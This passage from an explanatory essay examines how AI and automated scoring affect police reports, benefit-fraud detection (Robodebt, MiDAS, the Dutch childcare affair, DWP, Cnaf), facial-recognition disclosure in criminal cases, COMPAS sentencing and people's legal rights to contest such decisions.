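A case in Derbyshire, England, may raise this problem. On 22 October 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating a senior detective there for alleged gross misconduct, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over ‘inappropriate’ use of AI* (2026). The detective allegedly used AI to assess risk, justify decisions and create policy decisions, which in British policing are recorded choices about how to run an investigation. The force had allowed officers to use Copilot for drafting and summarizing since May 2025, on condition that they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data (IOPC, 2026). The detective allegedly entered such data. The investigation continues.

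HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the case concerns decision logs, in which detectives record their reasons for each step of an investigation. Defense lawyers may examine these logs. If a detective decided for himself and used Copilot only to tidy his wording, the log would still be informative. If Copilot supplied the reasons afterwards, a lawyer would be examining reasons that had played no part in the decision.

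Another Derbyshire officer is under separate criminal investigation for allegedly using AI to create evidence in several cases, Henrys reports in *Police officer being investigated ‘for using AI to create evidential material’*. In October 2026, the IOPC warned police chiefs that staff could unknowingly commit misconduct where a force's AI policy is unclear.

In November 2025, a two-sentence footnote in a 223-page opinion by US federal judge Sara Ellis criticized the use of ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report. The opinion concerned immigration agents' treatment of protesters and others in Chicago. Body-camera video showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asking it to write the report's narrative. Ellis had found discrepancies between the official accounts and the footage. She wrote that using ChatGPT this way undermined the agents' credibility and "may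 explain the inaccuracy of these reports", but she did not conclude that it caused the discrepancies.

In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. The judgment depends on the facts the officer faced, not on her motives. An officer who struck a man may have acted lawfully if the man was raising a bottle, but probably did not if his hands were empty and in plain view. Her report should therefore describe what she perceived when she used force.

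ChatGPT's only access to what the agent perceived is what he tells it. Given one sentence and some pictures, it fills the gaps with what such reports usually contain. Agents write these reports to explain why force was necessary, so it will probably add a justification. Adams told The Independent that the agent's method amounted to begging the software to invent facts. Draft One has more source material, but its audio also can't show that a man's hands were empty.

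### Reading the machine's account first

An officer who reads an AI draft before recalling the incident herself may come to remember the draft's version. This is conjecture, but research on witnesses gives it some support. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978), Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed students slides of a car accident and then asked them questions about it. Of the students whose questions mentioned the correct road sign, 75 percent later picked out the slide they had seen, compared with 41 percent of those whose questions mentioned a wrong sign.

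Samantha Chan and colleagues tested chatbots in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024). Two hundred people watched a video of a robbery. Those who then answered misleading questions from a chatbot that confirmed their mistakes formed more than three times as many false memories as those who had no interview. Both experiments used deliberately misleading questions, whereas Draft One bases its narrative on a recording of the incident, so it may correct an officer's memory as well as distort it.

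The effect would matter most in court, because officers may testify months after an incident and reread their reports beforehand. If Gilmore testified about the color of the car, the jury might think he remembered it, although he did not remember hearing it and had learned it from the draft. The recording could prove only that the other officer mentioned the color, not that Gilmore had noticed.

Cross-examination becomes harder too. EFF argues that without the first draft it is difficult to tell whether an officer is lying about which parts AI wrote. An honest officer also can't prove that a disputed sentence was hers. A department could reduce both problems by having officers dictate and save a short account before they open the draft, though this would take up some of the time the tool is supposed to save.

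### What Utah and California require

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that they had used AI to draft a report, and California became the second in October 2025, according to the Kiowa County Press. It is unclear whether any other state passed such a law in 2026. Utah's law requires a disclaimer that the report contains AI-generated content, and the officer must certify that she has checked it for accuracy. The law does not require agencies to keep the first draft.

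California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, sets rules for police reports drafted with AI. The report must name each AI program used and prominently state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI used. Vendors may not sell the information that police give them.

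California's requirement to keep the AI draft is more useful than its other main rule, which requires a disclaimer. A judge can use the draft to see which sentences came from software, while the disclaimer only warns her that some may have. Researchers could also count the errors that officers corrected and compare the rest of the text with the footage. EFF supported the law partly for this reason. Draft One was designed not to store its drafts, so agencies in California can use it lawfully only if Axon changes that or the agencies save the drafts themselves.

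Police might object that a defense lawyer could use every error in a draft to attack an officer who did her job by correcting it. The law partly addresses this by providing that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. If the draft says a car was blue and she changes it to green, she has not contradicted herself.

Some prosecutors prefer that police not use AI drafts at all. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. The office had seen one such report that was otherwise excellent but mentioned an officer who was not at the scene.

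California's definition of AI covers systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or from an officer's dictation. It may not cover an officer who types a sentence into ChatGPT and adds a few photographs. The law certainly would not apply to the agent in Ellis's footnote, because it binds only state and local agencies. It is also unclear whether the law would cover a Copilot search like the one in the West Midlands, where a person copied one false sentence into a report that the force otherwise presented as its own work.

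## When flags reach thousands of people in benefits and tax

A mistake in the software that checks benefit claims can harm more people than a false sentence in a police report, which affects only the people in one case. An agency can run the same check on its entire caseload overnight, so the mistake can harm everyone whose circumstances trigger it. Officials then review the flags one at a time, or not at all.

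### One mistake, many people

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims, and each decision has a 5 percent chance of being wrong. If clerks make unrelated mistakes, with one misreading a payslip and another overlooking a letter, the total will almost always be between 450 and 550 errors. If all 10,000 decisions depend on one rule that has a 5 percent chance of being wrong for everybody, there is a 95 percent chance of no errors and a 5 percent chance of 10,000. The average is 500 in both cases. Errors that share a cause are correlated, and you can't tell from an average error rate how many people they could affect at once.

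Correlated errors also make review less useful. A second clerk who applies the agency's faulty rule will confirm the first clerk's mistake, just as the same lookalike can fool both reviewers of a face match. But correlated errors are easier to correct, because once an agency discovers a faulty rule, it can list everyone affected and fix their cases together, which it can't do for scattered mistakes.

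### 300 flags a day

If software raises 300 flags a day and each takes 20 minutes to review, the agency needs 100 hours of review every day. An official might manage seven hours, so the agency needs about 14 officials. If it has only five, they can review 105 flags a day at that pace, leaving 195. After 20 working days, 3,900 claimants are waiting, and a newly flagged claim will wait another 37 working days. To keep up, the officials would have to cut each review to seven minutes, or the agency could raise the threshold for flagging claims and miss more fraud.

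The agency bears the cost of a slow queue if payments continue during the wait, and claimants bear it if payments stop. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a state audit found Michigan's unemployment agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022 and had made no payment in nearly 80 percent of them. Reviewing all 800,000 at 20 minutes each would take about 167 officials a full year. The agency had closed most of the 2.1 million investigations it recorded from January 2020, partly through rules in its software. A long enough queue can therefore lead an agency to return decisions to software.

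### Who has to prove what

An agency that wants money back from a claimant normally has to show that it overpaid her. A flag can shift the burden of proof, so that the agency presumes an overpayment and she has to disprove it. Suppose 1,000 people get a demand for money they don't owe, and 400 of them find and send in old payslips. If the agency treats silence as agreement, the other 600 have to pay, and its records will show 60 percent of its flags as correct.

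### Robodebt: annual income divided by 26

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the tax office also had records of it. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*, the department divided a person's yearly income by 26 to estimate what she had earned each fortnight. If the estimate did not match what she had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

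A hypothetical casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only while she has no work, and truthfully reports no income. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$200. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefits | What happened | What averaging implies |
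|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit paid | A$600 | A$600 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people claim benefits because their earnings stop and start. A mismatch was still a good reason to investigate, since some people do under-report their income, and a call to the employer could have established when this worker was paid. The department was wrong to treat the average as proof. In the preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who headed the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence.

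Australia's benefits service had used algorithms before, but Robodebt differed in its lack of human oversight, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Recipients had to show that the average was wrong. The scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024), so in 2016 someone might have needed payslips from five or six years earlier. The Royal Commission concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

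About 526,000 people received Robodebt notices, by Information Age's count. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 each, according to The New Daily (2023). *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. The New Daily values that settlement at A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and canceled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

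### MiDAS, with and without staff

Robodebt had almost no review, so it can't show how much review would have helped. Michigan gives a better idea. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS made some fraud findings on its own and started other cases that it referred to an investigator.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later rechecked 62,784 unappealed fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

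| How the agency made the finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The better-known error rate of 93 percent comes from an earlier check of 22,427 fraud findings made by computer alone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency was wrong to call them fraudsters but may have been right to ask for the money back, so neither figure is the share of people who owed nothing.

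Findings were about half as likely to be wrong when an investigator took part. The investigators' work probably explains some of that difference, but the agency did not assign them cases at random, so their cases may have been stronger to begin with. Even with an investigator involved, 44 percent of findings were reversed, which is far too high a rate for accusations of fraud.

The reasons for the reversals help explain why the investigators did not do better. The agency published them partway through its check, when it had reviewed 14,454 of the findings that involved staff and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of those reversals, it had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Someone who worked only in January and claimed benefits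 in March would therefore appear to have worked in March. Robodebt involved the same mistake over a longer period.

Averaging alone accounts for about 4,950 wrong findings, a third of the findings covered at that stage. These errors did not necessarily involve automation bias, because averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. An investigator who followed that practice carefully would have confirmed the computer's error. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming, since the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not.

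In another case, the claimant, a woman named Martin, averaged her own income. Her employer paid her every two weeks, and she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. According to Northern Express (2025), the mismatch led the system to produce a fraud finding that no official reviewed, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. A person reading both sets of figures would have seen that they could add up to the same total.

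Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud finding. In 2017 the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The University of Michigan (2024) reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, and that they also won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authorities pay childcare benefits in advance and calculate the exact entitlement afterwards. The benefits cover up to 96 percent of childcare costs for low-income families. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the "risk classification model" that the authorities adopted in 2013 to find incorrect applications.

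The developers built the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model added up points for several dozen risk factors, so an application scored higher the more it resembled earlier incorrect ones. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent those with the highest scores to an official. The model was partly self-learning, so its scoring could change without a programmer changing it.

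An official reviewed each selected application, knowing that the family was supposed to be a risk but not why its score was high. Selection suspended the family's payments before she reached a conclusion. Her employer had a reason to want her to find fraud, because the authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their new detection methods. If she found even a small fault, such as a missing signature on the childcare contract, the family could have to repay everything it had received.

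The burden of proof fell on the parents. In 2014, Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband supplied details of how they had spent their benefits, but the tax office kept demanding more documents, according to Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*. Amnesty International found that parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. If the authorities labeled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, they assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and did not let her repay in installments.

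The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. By that June, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received the promised compensation of at least €30,000. Others faced years of waiting.

Nobody has established how much of this harm the model caused. Amnesty International also attributes the scandal to harsh laws and officials' conduct, and officials flagged people in bulk without the model too. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Data-driven fraud profiling is still in dispute. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to it because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

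### Simple rules and learned models

Of the three systems, only the Dutch model was AI in today's sense, because it learned its scoring from examples. Robodebt's central step was dividing annual income by 26. MiDAS was a larger program, but simple averaging was also the fault behind most of the reversed decisions that had involved staff. Faults like these are easier to find than those in a learned model, which may treat a group badly without containing any single step that is wrong. Anyone who knows a few casual workers can see what is wrong with dividing their annual income by 26.

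The kind of system makes much less difference to the official reviewing one flagged claim, who needs the same evidence, time and authority whatever produced the flag. Either kind will also repeat its mistake for every claimant in the same position.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate the probability that a request for a Universal Credit advance is fraudulent. Before the department had this and other controls, every claimant had to attend a face-to-face meeting to get an advance, according to Civil Service World, so most claimants now have less to do.

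According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), officials refused requests flagged by the model 2.9 times as often as randomly sampled ones from April 2024 to March 2025. Most flags could still have been wrong. If officials had refused 2 percent of the random sample, for example, they would have refused only about 6 percent of the flagged requests.

The department also compared groups. In the table, a value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

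| Group | Comparison group | How often flagged | How often refused once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The result for people aged 55 to 65 is the clearest sign of a fault, because the model flagged them far more often even though those flags were less likely to be right. The gap was far wider for people over 65, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data. Flags on foreign nationals were right about as often as flags on UK nationals, but an honest foreign national was more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to have a request flagged and then approved. The same conflict between kinds of fairness arose with COMPAS. The department couldn't test for race or sex because too few claimants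 had answered its equality questions.

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination but promised to retrain the model. In August 2026, the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry, saying it was satisfied that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says some of the evidence was classified. Even when a model leaves out nationality, it can still give foreign nationals higher scores because of other claim details that are more common among them.

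Random checks would avoid these disparities, but officials would have to check 2.9 times as many people to refuse as many requests. Foreign nationals would then face more checks than they do now, as would everyone else. This is a good argument for some kind of targeting if the department needs to catch that much fraud. But DWP told Parliament that the model had led to only about 7,000 refusals and saved less than £5 million over three years, while the department pays out about £800 million in advances every year.

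### France's monthly scores

France's family benefits fund, Cnaf, uses a risk score to choose which households to inspect. The score draws on the data of more than 32 million people, and the software calculates over 13 million scores a month, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group. The group is one of 25 organizations asking France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to ban the algorithm. They object that low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. The case was still pending when ten of the organizations joined it in January 2026.

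Cnaf introduced a new version that month. La Quadrature du Net (2026) explains in a court filing that the new version analyzes two years of data and combines two scores, one for the months when Cnaf used a newer system of monthly income data and one for the months when it did not. Cnaf has published the programs, including the weight of each factor, so outsiders can work out how much a given circumstance raises the odds of a high score. Britain's DWP withholds such details because they might help fraudsters. La Quadrature du Net has used the published weights to argue that the new version still discriminates directly.

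Cnaf replies that the score only helps it choose whom to check, and that checks also find people who are owed money. The score leaves out sensitive variables such as sex and nationality. The model is designed to detect overpayments, not underpayments. According to minutes of Cnaf's ethics committee, this is because households or local offices eventually correct 90 percent of underpayments without the model, but only 40 percent of overpayments.

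### Whether a person really decides

DWP calls human review its "ultimate safeguard" and says that the model makes no automated decisions. The second claim is not literally true, because DWP describes some requests in the same document as "approved automatically", though few claimants will object to that. The claim is better supported for refusals. Officials don't see the score or know that a request came from the model, and the department mixes in requests that the model rated low risk. An official who refused requests out of habit would refuse flagged and low-risk requests equally often, so the factor of 2.9 suggests that officials are responding to something in the files.

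The Dutch official did not know the reasons for a score either, but she knew that the model had selected the family as a risk. This made her suspicious, and she had nothing to check her suspicion against. The British official has less reason to be suspicious, and the claimant loses little while the official decides, since the typical delay for a flagged request that is approved is one day.

But the British officials decide only whether to pay, not whom the model flags, so careful review can't remove the extra checks on older and foreign claimants. The department counts a flag as correct whenever officials refuse the request, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant raises the model's measured accuracy. The model may also have learned officials' past mistakes, like crime forecasts built on police records.

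The human role is more doubtful in France. A working group of Cnaf's ethics committee acknowledged in its November 2025 minutes a real risk that courts will treat the score as an automated decision if it proves decisive, even though a person takes part. This follows the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling. An inspector may decide freely what a household owes, but if she visits only households with high scores, the score determines who gets inspected.

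### Finding an error in the rule

An official who reviews single cases can overturn a wrong flag without discovering that the rule behind it is faulty. If 50 officials each see two odd cases a month, the agency has 100 such cases a month, but none of the officials has much reason to suspect a pattern. To find an error in the rule, a reviewer needs to know which facts produced the flag and how the software used them. She also needs to compare the results of many cases and check them against evidence from outside the system, such as weekly payslips.

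She doesn't need many cases. Suppose a rule is wrong for 10 percent of the people it flags. If she picks 50 flagged cases at random and investigates each one fully, her chance of finding no error is 0.9 to the power of 50, about 1 in 200. At two hours per case, this takes 100 hours, as long as reviewing one day's 300 flags. With a fault as common as Michigan's quarterly averaging, a dozen cases would almost certainly be enough to reveal it.

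Faults that affect only some groups take more data to find. DWP compared a year of requests across age groups and discovered that its model worked badly for older claimants. The officials handling those requests could not have noticed, since they didn't know which ones the model had flagged. Hiding the score protects their judgment in each case but prevents them from finding errors in the model, so an agency that does this needs other people to look for those errors.

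Finally, whoever finds a fault in a rule needs the authority to stop its use. Australian tribunals struck down income averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income until November 2019.

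## How an affected person can learn the grounds and contest them

Contestation is a person's practical ability to learn the grounds of a decision and have it changed. The person has to know that AI played a part, learn what it contributed, get the means to test that contribution, and reach someone with the power to change the result. The Australians who successfully challenged income averaging at a tribunal, for example, first had to find out what they were appealing against. A failure at one step usually makes the later ones useless. A defense lawyer who doesn't know about a face search won't ask for the list of candidates, however generous the disclosure rules are.

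### Reasons and explanations

A reason for a decision is a fact that justifies the outcome under the rule that applies. Britain generally does not pay Universal Credit to people with more than £16,000 in savings, so "you have £17,000 in savings" is a reason to refuse a claim. An explanation of a model describes how its inputs produced its output, such as "your score rose by 12 points because you recently changed address". A claimant can contest the reason with a bank statement showing that she has less, but she might confirm every detail of the explanation and still not know why moving house should affect her claim.

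An official can also have a good reason for a decision without understanding the software that led her to it. If a clerk opens a file because of an unexplained flag and finds undeclared savings, the savings are the reason for refusing the claim. The claimant needs an explanation of the model mainly when the clerk treats the flag itself as a ground for refusal.

### Finding out that AI was used

Douglas MacMillan and colleagues at The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used face recognition. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes their 2024 report that the authorities routinely did not tell defendants about its use. Maryland, Montana and Washington require disclosure to defendants before trial, according to Reason's *New Jersey Supreme Court Requires Transparency for Facial Recognition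 Evidence* (2026).

The rule that a facial recognition match is only an investigative lead protects people from arrest on a match alone, but it also gives police an argument for not disclosing the match. "It's not evidence," the police chief of Middleburg Heights, Ohio, says in News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. His suburb of 15,000 people ran 1,377 face searches in 2025. A defendant still has good reason to want to know about a match, because a wrong one can determine whose picture the witness sees.

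Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Britain has required central departments to publish records of certain tools since 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The US federal inventory of December 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, and agencies classed 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Both counts are now old, and nobody can check how complete they are because there is no independent list of what the agencies use. The US inventory also leaves out county courts and city police.

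Even a complete register would list only the tools agencies use, not the cases in which they use them. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, pays Clearview AI $60,000 for a year's use. In just under six months, the county ran 975 searches for 158 police agencies, and officials refused to tell News 5 Cleveland which agencies they were. A defendant could learn from a register entry for the contract that the county has the software, but not whether his local police use it or whether anyone had searched for his face. A sentence in the police report disclosing the search would help him more.

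### What police told the judge in the Tolbert case

Police apply for a search warrant without telling the person concerned, so that person cannot contest it before the search. Only the judge can question the grounds at that stage, so she depends on what the police tell her.

In February 2024, a man fatally shot another in the back on a Cleveland street. Cameras recorded the shooting, but not clearly enough to identify anyone, according to ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Days later, detectives watching live cameras saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and gait go from the area of a nearby apartment building to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Fusion Center, a regional police intelligence center, which ran a Clearview search. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert, who was on parole at an apartment in that building.

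The detective applied for a warrant to search the apartment. He swore that police had "received an identification" of the suspect from "the recovered surveillance video" through the Fusion Center. He did not mention face recognition or the other people in the results. Police found a pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit, and prosecutors charged Tolbert with murder.

The wording also left unclear which video police had searched. A judge might have thought that someone had recognized the killer in footage of the killing. The software had only identified the man in the shop, probably correctly, since police had seen him at the address where Tolbert lived. Detectives linked that man to the killing through their own comparison. Tolbert's lawyers also argued that footage from that night showed the suspect entering and leaving a different building.

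The search results came with a warning that they were leads and not permitted as evidence in "any court filing". Tolbert's lawyers argued that the detective should have told the judge about the warning. If the warning is instead read as an instruction to keep the results out of his application, he should have left out the "identification" as well.

In January 2025, the trial judge suppressed the evidence from the apartment, so prosecutors could not use it at trial. He compared the face search to an anonymous informant. The next month, an appeals court refused to make him explain his ruling (Law360, *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence*, 2025). In September, the same court reversed the ruling because he had not made the necessary findings (Calabrese, *State v. Tolbert*, 2025).

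The judge had to apply the rule from *Franks v. Delaware* on false or misleading statements in a warrant application. Ohio also has a rule on hidden inferences, from *State v. Castagnola* (2015). In that case, a suspect said he had looked up an address in court records. A detective inferred that he had done so online with his computer, but didn't tell the judge reviewing the warrant application that this was an inference. An officer must disclose an inference if it bears directly on probable cause and takes complicated reasoning to reach. If the officer hides one deliberately or with conscious indifference, the warrant is invalid. If the officer was negligent, the court replaces the inference with the omitted facts and considers whether the corrected application would have justified the warrant.

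The trial judge suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed again. The ACLU filed its brief in the second appeal in April 2026. In June, News 5 Cleveland still described the evidence as suppressed. The September 2025 ruling had left open whether police must disclose a face search.

The state could have had a good case for the warrant without the software if the detective had included one more fact in his application. According to a police report, the door the man used opens directly into Tolbert's apartment, which would connect the man to the apartment whatever his name was. The building has several apartments, so without this fact, his use of the door doesn't connect him to a particular one.

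Suppression has a serious drawback, since a jury might never hear about a gun that police believe was the murder weapon. Ohio's attorney general argues that the jury should hear about it, Biometric Update reports. But if police can hide a facial recognition search and still use the evidence it leads to, they have little reason to disclose the next search, which may have matched the wrong person.

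### What prosecutors must give the defense

Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), American prosecutors must give defendants evidence that favors them and could affect the outcome. A New Jersey appeals court applied this rule to face recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). A New York police analyst had named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match for an armed robber, and two witnesses then picked him from photographs. The court ordered prosecutors to hand over details of the face recognition search so that his lawyers could question its reliability and ask whether police had overlooked someone else. Arteaga later pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail, so his lawyers never challenged the match at trial.

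New Jersey's Supreme Court confirmed much of this duty in *State v. Miles* in June 2026. Prosecutors must identify the software and its maker and supply the original photograph and publicly available error rates, according to Reason. Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest* adds to this list the reference databases, every version of the probe image and any candidates the software returned. The source code stays secret unless the defendant can justify a request for it.

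In the investigation of a 2021 murder in Jersey City, one search ranked Tybear Miles eighth of ten candidates, while another put five pictures of him in the top five places. With these details, his lawyers can ask why the results differed and whether police looked into anyone ranked above him.

They may gain less from this than the ruling suggests. An informant who had not seen the murder watched footage from a nearby camera and identified a man in it as "Fat Daddy". Police then took the probe image from Fat Daddy's Instagram page. A correct match would therefore show only that the page pictured Miles. His sister and a former girlfriend also identified him in footage from before the murder, but no witness identified him as the shooter.

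Keeping the source code secret does less harm with face recognition than with a points formula. A face recognition system's output depends on a very large set of numbers learned from photographs, so a lawyer who read the code would not learn why two faces got similar scores. An expert could learn more by repeating the search with slightly different versions of the probe image. Published error rates help only if the test photographs were about as poor as the probe.

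In Washington, D.C., police apparently linked two searches to identify a suspect in a June 2026 shooting. Clearview matched footage of the shooting to an online image, and police then ran that image through their own mugshot database and got a name. If each search has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that both are right is only 64 percent. A lawyer who learned only about the mugshot search would see a comparison of two fairly clear pictures and miss the weaker match between the footage and the online image. The suspect's lawyer told the court that she had never heard of such a process, and the judge ordered prosecutors to provide more information.

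Police also have to keep the results. After a 2020 burglary in Saint Paul, Minnesota, an analyst received 20 booking photographs from a face recognition search and ruled out several people by eye. She named one man as a possible match but didn't save the results, so his lawyers could not see who else had been on the list. Judge Andrew Gordon barred the search evidence in September 2024 because the software and the analyst's process did not reliably give accurate results. His order, which the ACLU attached to its brief, let the prosecution continue because an independent tip had named the same man.

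### Secret weights and the Loomis warnings

Eric Loomis knew that a Wisconsin court had considered his COMPAS score when sentencing him, and he could see the score. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the way the tool weighed its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in *State v. Loomis* because he could check the answers and criminal record that went into the score.

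Checking the inputs to a score helps a person contest it, but they also need to know how the inputs are weighted. Rebecca Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York who was refused parole after a high COMPAS score and found a mistake in one of the answers about him. He could not show how much the mistake mattered without knowing how many points the answer was worth. Depending on that number, correcting it could have moved him into a lower risk category or changed nothing.

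The Loomis court required each score to come with written warnings that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case (2017) objects that these warnings don't indicate how strong the criticisms are, and that judges are poorly equipped to work that out. This seems right, because a judge who reads that a score may be inaccurate doesn't know whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. She could make better use of a sentence such as "of Wisconsin defendants with this score, 45 percent were rearrested within two years".

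Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, since a competitor could copy a formula that took years to develop. Wexler replies that courts can let the defense examine the formula under an order not to share it, as they do in commercial disputes. A federal court in Houston suggested another solution in 2017, when teachers challenged secret performance scores that could get them fired. The court reasoned that if a secret algorithm makes a fair process impossible, the agency should stop using it for those decisions and the company can keep its secret. This puts the burden on the agency that chose the product instead of on the person the product scores.

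### Idaho's disability budgets

People in Idaho who challenged their disability budgets completed all four steps of contesting a decision, though it took years. *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (Jay Stanley, 2017) describes the case. The state's Medicaid program, which pays for health and care services, used a formula to set yearly budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. Some of their budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not adequately explain why. Several of them sued in 2012. The state first called the formula a trade secret, but the court ordered it to disclose the formula. Experts then found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula from the rest.

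In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), federal judge B. Lynn Winmill held that Idaho's formula for setting Medicaid budgets was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their budgets, violating their right to due process. The state agreed in a 2017 settlement to develop a new formula. No claimant could have shown the flaw from her own file, because the result might just have looked low. The lawsuit succeeded because it gave experts access to the data behind everyone's budgets and because the judge could order a remedy for the whole group. He had also ordered the state to restore earlier budgets during the case, and many people could not have waited for the outcome without that money.

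### What explanation EU law requires

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk.

The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against hers. National law cannot automatically give trade secrets priority.

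Suppose the company tells her that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She can correct her move-in date if it is wrong, or wait until she has lived there long enough. But she still can't tell whether length of residence reliably predicts who pays their bills. To challenge the rule, she would need evidence about other customers, as the plaintiffs in Idaho did.

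This right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated. The SCHUFA ruling extends it to scores that someone else relies on heavily, but it may not cover decisions in which an official gives a score only modest weight. An official's real involvement in a decision can therefore weaken the affected person's right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act partly fills this gap by giving people a right to have the role of certain high-risk systems explained, even when a person made the decision. However, the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems.

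### Whether an official can give reasons for an output she can't explain

Critics of opaque tools often argue that officials who use them cannot give lawful reasons. The argument has five premises.

1. The law requires the official to give reasons for her decision.
2. Those reasons must be the grounds on which she actually decided.
3. The software's output was one of those grounds.
4. An output is an adequate reason only if she can explain how the facts of the case produced it.
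5. She cannot explain that.

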